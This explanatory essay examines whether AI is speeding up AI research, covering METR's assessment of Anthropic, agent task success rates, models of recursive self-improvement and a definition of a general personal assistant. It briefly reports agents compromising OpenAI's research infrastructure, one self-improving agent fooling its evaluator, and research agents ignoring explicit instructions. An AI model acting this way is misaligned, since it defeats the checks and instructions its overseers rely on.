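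In Anthropic's most ambitious experiment, agents ran a whole research project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Someone must judge whether a finding holds at full scale before it goes into the next model.

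OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models had come from, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea but got it to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

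These are a few people's recollections, and it is hard to say who deserves credit for an idea that emerged in a long conversation. But researchers have a reason to credit themselves, so their accounts are more believable when they credit an AI system instead. One interviewee had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

### Training the next model

Faults are common during the main training run of a large model, and agents already help deal with them. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. At Anthropic, a routine software upgrade once started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes,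 and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, where Anthropic would normally expect two or three days.

An AI system can also speed up the training of its own underlying model. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, an agent that runs on the company's Gemini models. It proposes changes to a program, tests them automatically and builds on the ones that score best, much like the systems that rewrite their own scaffolds. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication that Gemini's training uses constantly, which made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

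Making the operation 23% faster removed about 19% of the time it took, so a 1% saving in training time means the operation had taken up only about a twentieth of the total. That saving is worth a lot of money on a run of this size, but it doesn't make the next model noticeably smarter or, by itself, make AlphaEvolve much better at finding the next saving.

People still decide what to train and when to stop. In July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

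### How much faster one company is moving

The figures so far describe tasks, lines of code or opinions. Finding out whether the models are improving faster requires comparing several generations of them, including unreleased ones. METR made this comparison in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

METR is a nonprofit funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it access to their models. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's summary, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of improvements in training efficiency, computing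 budgets, staff numbers, internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done autonomously. The researchers also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide information it considered too sensitive.

METR's main measurement uses an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

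METR is confident that the change did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It puts the share due to AI at around 80%, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It's easy to misread that figure as meaning that AI does 80% of the research. Let the old rate of progress be 1 and the new rate 1.9. The increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so without the additional help from AI the rate would be about 1.18. Then

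1.9/1.18 ≈ 1.6

On these figures, Anthropic's models are improving about 1.6 times as fast as they would if its researchers still had only the AI help of the earlier period. People with AI assistants could achieve this speedup without any AI working by itself. METR's interviewees said that AI speeds up R&D mainly by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

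Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He agreed with many of METR's findings and added that it is hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds the company up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his reply in full.

In informal Slack polls, employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because a person who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

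Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's agreement with Anthropic let the company remove any non-public information from the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish said that the details were commercially valuable and that they might show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is plausible, but the removals leave the public relying on METR's judgement for the part that would explain the acceleration. METR does appear willing to contradict the company. It also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the report understated how much progress was accelerating.

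The 1.9 could be wrong in either direction. The index uses tasks with easily checked answers, and AI companies may be improving faster on those than on anything else. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. The newest models pull the estimate up. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had recently published because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there was one jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the trend.

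A similar index at OpenAI shows less sign of acceleration. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the company's internal rate of progress since August 2025 as 16.4 points a year. Epoch AI's estimate of progress since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The OpenAI rate is only 17% higher, but the periods overlap, so the comparison could easily hide a larger change.

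### A steeper fall in loss

OpenAI has also published a record of its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | everything before it)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives losses on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 typically gave the right next token a probability of about 40%, and the 0.76 model about 47%. The steps look small, but each brought abilities that the earlier models lacked.

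The loss of OpenAI's models has fallen much more steeply in 2026 than before, as the company notes. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell a long way between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

However, loss measures only pretraining. In the years when it barely changed, OpenAI's models improved greatly through later training and longer reasoning. Because loss shows hardly any progress in those years, whatever follows looks very fast by comparison.

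The losses may also not be comparable across models. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the newer models' losses would look too high, which would understate progress up to 2025 and exaggerate the later acceleration. OpenAI also acknowledges that it tested on a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though thezvi doubts it.

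Even if the whole acceleration is real, it is weak evidence of AI building AI, because OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to automation. OpenAI also says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models, which fits what the pretraining researchers said about Codex.

### When nobody steers

The agents in METR's speedrun test had to find improvements by themselves. According to The Decoder, the speedrun's maintainer estimated that the project could in principle adopt about 70% of their ideas, and praised one optimisation from GPT-5.5. But many of the ideas weren't very original, and the gains were small. Failed ideas are normal in this work. Two of the most active human contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

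*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) set agents a much less clearly defined task. Kirgis and colleagues asked researchers who had written two AI papers that were not yet public to write down their main research questions. Agents then had six days, computing power and thousands of dollars of credit to answer the same questions, on which the researchers had spent months. The researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

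The team then spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes what they found. The agents did the engineering and proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers. But they soon dropped those directions after testing them on poor or made-up data, and they gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. They finished with more than half of their credit unspent. The agents also consulted AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to the paper instead of trying something new.

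Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew they were reading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach. But the logs show specific failures that don't depend on the reviewers' taste, such as ignoring explicit instructions about how long to spend exploring.

### How all of this can be true

An agent that fails alone can still save a supervised researcher a good deal of time. Take a task that would occupy a person for three hours and that the agent completes 46% of the time, as at OpenAI. Suppose that it takes 20 minutes to give the instructions and check the result, and that the person does the whole task by hand whenever the agent fails. The expected time is

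20 + 0.54 × 180 ≈ 117 minutes

so the person gets through such tasks about 1.5 times as fast. In reality a short correction often rescues a failed attempt, which would save more time, but some mistakes get past the check, which would cost time later.

If a research project needs ten such tasks in a row, each depending on the one before, and nobody checks the work, the agent completes all ten in fewer than one in 2,000 projects. The real odds are better because agents catch some of their own mistakes, but Kirgis and colleagues found them poor at backtracking after a direction had failed. The same success rate could therefore explain both a much faster company and two rejected papers.

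The projects also differed in whether the agents had a score to aim at. The agents that studied how a weak model can supervise a strong one could see after every experiment whether they had moved closer to 100%. Claude also had a score to track when it sped up the training code. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no score and had to decide for themselves whether a result was interesting, which is where they went wrong. But a score isn't sufficient, since the speedrun has one too and the best agent in METR's test gained only about 1.5%, probably because the volunteers had already found most of the easy improvements.

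Ramez Naam, a sceptic about forecasts of imminent superintelligence, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents handle much shorter tasks inside companies than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. The figures support his first claim. On METR's set of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours about half the time, according to Anthropic. In October 2026, with newer models, OpenAI's agents completed just under half of real research tasks that take two to four hours. Real tasks come with vague instructions and unfamiliar code, and many have no automatic test of success.

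METR's figure of 1.9 comes from benchmarks, so it may exaggerate how much faster models are improving at messy work. But the acceleration does not seem to be imaginary, because OpenAI's success rate on real tasks of that length also doubled in seven months.

Timing may explain some of the disagreement. Kirgis and colleagues published in July and tested agents that were available before then, whereas METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic finished training as late as October. The newest models might do better on the same two research questions. A fair test would require that they had no exposure to the human papers, which is harder to guarantee once those papers are public.

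## When improvement compounds and when it stalls

In its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That estimate doesn't show whether improvement will keep accelerating as AI helps build better AI, settle at a faster pace, or slow as the easy gains run out. An assistant that writes its own skills could follow any of these paths on a smaller scale.

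### Good's argument

Good made the classic case for a runaway speed-up in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has four steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
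4. An "intelligence explosion" would then certainly follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

The first three steps are well reasoned, but the fourth needs a premise that Good left out, about how quickly each machine can produce the next. If the first machine takes a year to design the second, the second takes two years to design the third, and the third takes four years to design the fourth, progress slows down even though each machine is better than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. An explosion may not follow if ideas become harder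 to find or if some other input runs short.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later used the term "seed AI" for a program that starts well below the level of Good's machine but understands its own design well enough to keep improving it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, he also popularised, and may have coined, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" while extending Good's argument. The missing premise matters even more for a seed AI, which could stall long before it overtook its human designers.

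### A model of the loop

Economists often describe innovation with a formula that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much an AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and let E be research effort. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is less than 1 if the researchers get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

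Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in step with A. With suitable units, the formula becomes

dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate, which is this divided by A, is A^(λ−β). It rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Each doubling of A takes 2^(−(λ−β)) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next ones go as follows:

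| λ − β | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | 20 years |

In the first row, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. This can't happen, so the exponents must change at some point, and the model can't predict when. In the last row, progress slows but never stops. A slowing loop can still improve quickly for a while if its first doublings are short. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example in which the first doubling takes one month and each later one takes 35% longer than the one before. The software still improves about 30-fold in the first year.

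### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually report the ratio r = λ/β, which is roughly the number of times software doubles when the total research on it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

The best data come from chess, where developers of the open-source engine Stockfish log every change they test and how much stronger it makes the program. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses these records to estimate an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is below the threshold of 1, but not by enough to rule out a value above it. For four other kinds of software, including computer vision, the central estimates are above 1, but each relies on a single average growth rate and none is statistically significant.

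*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for three areas of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the 90% intervals for these estimates, and only one interval lies entirely above 1.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 0.25–0.32 | – |
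| Stockfish | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Three areas of AI research | 1.2–1.9 | 90% intervals from 0.4–2.7 to 1.1–3.2 |
| AI software, while computing power grows | 1–4 | Forethought's best guess |
| AI software, with computing power fixed | 0.5–2 | Forethought's best guess |

Chan and colleagues average the exponents for the three areas to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they find that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months.

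The speed of that rise depends heavily on λ. A value of 1.40 means twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the duplicated effort that Chan and colleagues list among the obstacles. If λ were 0.7 and r stayed the same, the tenfold rise would take about 32 months.

A more basic problem with the data is that computing power grew quickly throughout the period these estimates cover, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger experiments. Forethought roughly halves its estimate for this reason. Other gaps in the data make the results too low. Most estimates leave out progress in later training and in scaffolds, and they miss improvements that let AI do something new rather than the same thing more efficiently. Researchers also often measure effort by counting authors on published papers, which is a crude guide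 to effort inside a company.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by asking how much a better model speeds up research. On their rough figures, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity over about that period, and

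4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% a point. To reach 15% a point, the gain would have had to be more than ninefold. The true figure is probably below 9%, because staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But it is an average over more than a year, and recent points have probably been worth more than early ones. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

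### Work that AI does not speed up

If AI makes half of a job instantaneous and leaves the other half alone, the job gets done at most twice as fast. Kwa applies this limit to AI research in a calculation based on Anthropic's code figures.

Kwa starts from the eightfold rise in merged code per person. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that the new code is as valuable per line as the old, that AI helps with nothing else, and that people divide their time sensibly. He then uses a standard formula in which coding and other work count equally:

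researcher output = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 2.8

So eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the output. Research also needs computing power, which AI assistance doesn't increase. Kwa borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. The pace of research then rises by

2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8

Kwa finds that output rises by a factor similar to 2.8 whether code is of little use without more thinking or can easily replace other work. In the first case, researchers would shift their time from coding to thinking. Eight times the code would then mean that AI had made coding at least 23 times as fast, because they would spend only about 17% of their time on it, leaving two thirds more time for everything else. In the second case, they would spend nearly all their time coding.

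Most objections are about the value of the code. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, and some of the extra lines may have added nothing. People also use AI to write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. One commenter pointed out that much of Anthropic's new code probably goes into products rather than research, and that employees have a reason to write a lot of code when their company publicises how much they write. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thought the increase in useful code might be closer to 2.5-fold. By Kwa's formulas, that would mean 1.6 times the output and 1.3 times the pace.

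Kwa replies that most of the rise came after AI was already writing most of the code, so wordier code can't explain much of it. He estimates that researcher output is about 2.5 times its old level, slightly below the result of his formula, and both figures are far below eightfold. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports a lower estimate from the spring of 2026, with researchers 1.6 times as productive and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast.

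This brake weakens if AI takes over more kinds of work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better software. Efficiency lets the same chips do more of the work that AI can already do, while capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If a tenth of the work has to go at human speed, research can speed up at most tenfold, however many AI researchers there are. If greater capability cuts that share to a twentieth, the limit rises to twentyfold. A loop that only makes AI more efficient will run into this limit sooner than one that also makes it more capable. Nobody has good data on which research tasks AI will take over last.

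### Computing power for experiments

Chan and colleagues estimate that if an AI researcher could do the work of a human expert at today's running costs, a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least two million of them. But most of their ideas would need testing, which also requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its R&D computing power for final training runs and nearly all the rest for experiments.

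How much a shortage of computing power would slow self-improvement depends on whether small experiments are good enough. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the first, extra labour could easily make up for the shortage. In the second, which assumed that experiments had to grow along with the largest models, extra labour was almost useless without more chips. They could not determine from the data which version was right.

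The evidence is mixed on whether the computing power needed for experiments will stall improvement. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models that had used less than a thousandth of the computing power. More efficient software also lets each experiment use less computing power, but this doesn't help if experiments must grow along with the largest models, which themselves grow as software becomes more efficient. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithms that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and test.

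Software progress could speed up greatly before a shortage of chips stopped it from accelerating further. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a formula in which labour can only partly replace computing power. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. An explosion would therefore end, but only after years of progress had taken place in weeks.

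Training runs also take time, sometimes three months or more. A company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten them. In Forethought's example, a company whose training has become 30 times as efficient could train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. Each generation would then improve less than it could have, so progress would accelerate more slowly.

### Weak evaluators

In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that improved its own rules of thumb. The rules, including those for making new rules, were pieces of code that the program could modify, combine and test. This gave it a recursive loop long before language models existed. But Ren and colleagues, following a criticism that Schmidhuber made in 1987, explain that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user. Lenat interpreted its output and removed unproductive rules by hand, because the program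 had no reliable way to tell which rules deserved credit for a good result.

A weak evaluator can stop a system from improving once good proposals become rare. Suppose that each good change improves the system by 1%, each bad one sets it back by 1%, and the evaluator accepts 90% of good changes and 10% of bad ones. If a quarter of the proposals are good, the system accepts about 22 good changes and 8 bad ones out of every 100 proposals, and it improves. If only one in ten is good, it accepts nine of each and stops improving.

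Running ten times as many AI researchers would not help, because they would produce ten times as many bad proposals as well as good ones. The system needs a better evaluator, such as a more informative test or a person who catches the bad changes, as Lenat did. An agent may also learn to fool the evaluator, as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did.

Good evaluators are much easier to build for some kinds of work than for others. A program can time a piece of code or check a proof in seconds, but it can take months to find out whether a drug works or whether a company's new strategy was wise. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with improving algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones, so AI might make rapid progress in mathematics and software while a personal assistant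 improved much more slowly at tasks such as dealing with landlords.

### Which paths can compound

**Memory and skills.** A skill library has the weakest loop of the four paths, because most skills don't help the agent write the next one. The most useful skills also tend to come first. Suppose an assistant's most common job comes up 100 times a year, the second most common 50 times, the third 33 times and so on. It would use skills for the ten most common jobs 293 times a year. It would use skills for the next ninety only 226 times, and would have more skills to search through each time.

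An agent can strengthen its self-improvement loop by improving how it writes skills, as Tao and colleagues' agent did. However, the same frozen model has to write, judge and carry out the skills. Once the agent has good instructions for most of its jobs, better instructions can't fix most of the remaining failures, so the gains will probably level off until the developer supplies a better model.

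**Its own program.** An agent that becomes better at coding can also become better at editing itself, so this path has a real loop. But the program is only one part of the system. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which the costs of two necessary processes add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If they start out equal and only A₂ improves, A can never more than double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Progress is fast while the improving part is the weak one, and then it stalls because the other part is holding the system back. A scaffold around a frozen model is likely to follow this pattern.

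When an agent trains **its own weights**, improvement can compound strongly, because a better model can learn from harder problems. This lasts only as long as the evaluator can still grade the answers accurately. A proof checker is as reliable on hard proofs as on easy ones, but R-Zero's majority vote became less accurate as the questions got harder, and the model eventually got worse.

Building **successor models** differs from improving a skill library or a scaffold because no part of the system has to stay fixed. Developers can replace the model that limits those other methods, along with its training data, its tests and the chips it runs on. A better model also takes over more of the research that only people could do before. Progress will probably still come in spurts, since AI helps more with some parts of training than with others, but researchers can work on whichever part is holding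 back the rest.

Computing power isn't fixed in practice either. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Progress could therefore continue even if r were below 1, just as computer hardware kept improving for decades while its makers spent more and more on research. It would then depend on outside money and electricity as well as the software loop. Those can also run short, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

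## What makes a personal assistant general

A general assistant must be able to take on new kinds of job. This depends on what it can access and remember as well as on how capable its model is, so a better model alone is not enough. The expenses agent, for example, could improve until it never missed a receipt, but its user would still have to book their own dentist appointments.

### Four dimensions

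Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Besides autonomy, they use efficacy (how much an agent can change its surroundings), goal complexity (how involved a goal it can pursue) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do). In simplified form, with "principal" again meaning whoever the agent works for, the grades are:

| Grade | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
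|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Only observes | No goal | Can do no task |
| 1 | Does one task alone; the principal directly oversees the rest | Limited effects in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks while the principal stands ready to take over | Limited effects through people, or substantial ones in a simulation | One goal that takes a more complex series of actions | A family of related tasks, such as board games |
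| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions | Limited physical effects, substantial effects through people, or near-full control of a simulation | Breaks a goal into subgoals | Several fields that need different abilities |
| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances | Substantial physical effects, or near-full control through people | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them hard | Most fields of human mental work |
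| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Near-full control of a physical environment | Sets its own goals without limit and interprets vague ones | Every human mental task |

A system can score high on one dimension and low on another. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a Waymo self-driving car a 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but only a 2 for generality, because it only drives. ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot from 2022, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as a browser both get a 3 for generality, but Claude scores one grade higher on each of the other three dimensions. By these grades, early chatbots already had much of the breadth an assistant needs but lacked the ability to act.

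*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) argues that an agent's autonomy depends on how people configure it, its ability to pursue complex goals depends on its model and memory, and the range of actions it can take depends on its tools. A developer can therefore make a chatbot much more like an assistant without changing the model's weights, and a user can change an assistant's autonomy in a settings menu.

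The efficacy scale fits personal assistants poorly. It has three kinds of environment: simulated, physical, and "mediated", where an agent affects the world only through people. A bank transfer fits none of these, because it moves real money without a person carrying it out or the agent touching a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish environments by whether changes last, whether anyone can reverse them, and how they affect other people. By those criteria, an assistant that can send money is closer to the physical category than its lack of a body suggests.

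A general assistant doesn't need a 5 on every scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable because the principal loses control. They make an exception for agents whose abilities and effects are tightly limited and whose aims are reliably right. Most people would not want a human assistant with full autonomy either.

### Persistence, access and new skills

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an example task for Dots, the personal agents the company launched in September 2026. A Dot finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. The example is the company's illustration, not a measured result, but it shows three properties that the four dimensions leave out.

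The Dot has to remember the purchase and keep watching the price, which takes **persistence between sessions**. Two agents could get the same grades on all four scales even if one forgot everything overnight. Forgetting matters little for tasks such as summarising a report, but many of the jobs that people delegate consist mostly of waiting and following up, such as chasing a landlord about a boiler. If the assistant lacked persistence, its user would have to remind it to contact the landlord again.

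The Dot also needs **access to accounts**, here the shop's website and the inbox that holds the receipt. This access can be partial. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) explains that users of Muse, the personal agent Meta launched three weeks before Dots, can let it read their email but not send any. An agent with only read access could find the lower price and draft the request, but the user would have to send it.

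How general an assistant is also depends on the kind of tools it has. Stein separates narrow tools, such as one that only transfers a particular cryptocurrency, from general ones, such as a browser or a program that runs any code. With a browser, an assistant can at least try any shop that has a website, including those its developer has never heard of, instead of needing a separate tool for each shop.

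The last property is **acquiring missing skills without a developer**. Suppose the shop accepts refund requests only through an unfamiliar online form. An assistant limited to what its developer prepared has to stop there, but a more general one works out what information the form requires and fills it in, or writes a script to do so.

An agent that can find and install tools itself can gain an ability months before its developer adds it. In December 2024, an unofficial tool that let agents use Google Calendar appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to Stein, Anthropic added a ready-made version to its assistant in April 2025 and OpenAI did so in August. An agent that installed the public tool when it came out would have had a working calendar four to eight months earlier than one that waited for its developer.

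Muse has some of this generality. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* reports that it can set up its own connection to a service that offers a public API (an interface for other programs). Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Engadget that because Muse can also build its own software, "it isn't really limited in what it can do". That is an overstatement, because many services have no public API, and a script that connects to a service may still not do what the user wants.

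### A working definition

These properties suggest defining a general personal assistant as one that can take on most tasks a person could delegate to a human assistant with the same accounts, acquiring missing skills by itself. This definition is a proposal rather than established usage, and several of its terms need explaining.

"Most" should refer to kinds of task. Suppose someone delegates 100 jobs a month, of which 70 are calendar changes and the other 30 are each a different kind. A program that only changes calendars would do 70% of the jobs, but people wouldn't call it general because it would do only one of the 31 kinds.

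The phrase "a human assistant" sets a standard for quality as well as for the range of tasks. An assistant that attempts everything and gets most of it wrong has not usefully taken on the work. A reasonable standard is an ordinary, competent human assistant, who makes mistakes but usually notices when a task is beyond them and says so.

The condition "with the same accounts" makes the comparison fair, because a human assistant who couldn't open the employer's inbox couldn't do much either. The condition also excludes most physical work, such as collecting a suit from the cleaner's, unless the assistant can arrange it by phone or online.

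*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2024) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) differently, by combining breadth with performance. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise the scheme, a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It is "competent" if it matches the median skilled adult on most of them, "expert" at the 90th percentile and "virtuoso" at the 99th. The paper places the chatbots of around 2024 at "emerging", the level below competent. A personal assistant could do everything its user would ever delegate and still fall short of competent AGI because it was bad at chemistry, while a model that reached expert level in every subject could be useless as an assistant because it had no memory or accounts.

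François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In his view, a skill alone proves little, because a developer can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He would instead judge a system by how little experience it needs to master something it was not prepared for.

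These two approaches can rank assistants in opposite orders. Imagine a user with 100 kinds of job, each of which comes up once a month. Assistant A can do 90 of them from the start but can't learn the rest. Assistant B can do only 40, but it masters any other kind after failing at it twice. On the first day, A is far ahead on breadth, but B is far ahead on Chollet's measure. Over the first year each of them fails 120 times, A by failing at the same ten jobs every month and B by failing twice at each of 60. After that, A keeps failing ten times a month and B doesn't fail at all. The working definition requires both breadth and acquisition, and the example suggests why a user would want both, since few people would put up with B's first two months.

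The most demanding definition comes from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, whose theoretical agent AIXI performs optimally across every environment a computer could simulate. No computer can run AIXI, so it serves as an ideal to compare real systems with.

People in the industry don't agree on what counts as AGI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether the model met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Whether an assistant is general is a narrower question and easier to test, because somebody could list the kinds of jobs that people delegate to human assistants and count how many the assistant completes.

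### Four hard cases

AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play Go but couldn't play draughts or book a table. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give its predecessor, AlphaGo, the lowest grade for generality that any working system can get. Self-improvement is therefore not sufficient for generality, because a system can keep getting better at one task without becoming able to do others.

A chatbot with no accounts and no way to act fails the definition, however much it knows. Suppose its developer adds a browser, the user's accounts and a calendar of outstanding jobs, then freezes the system so that its weights never change and it saves no lessons or skills. If the model is good enough, it could still work out the unfamiliar refund form while filling it in, then forget the solution. Live-SWE-agent already works this way for software faults, writing tools during a task and discarding them at the end. Such an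 assistant can learn the skills it lacks, though it has to relearn them each time. It could meet the definition without any lasting change to itself, so self-improvement isn't necessary either.

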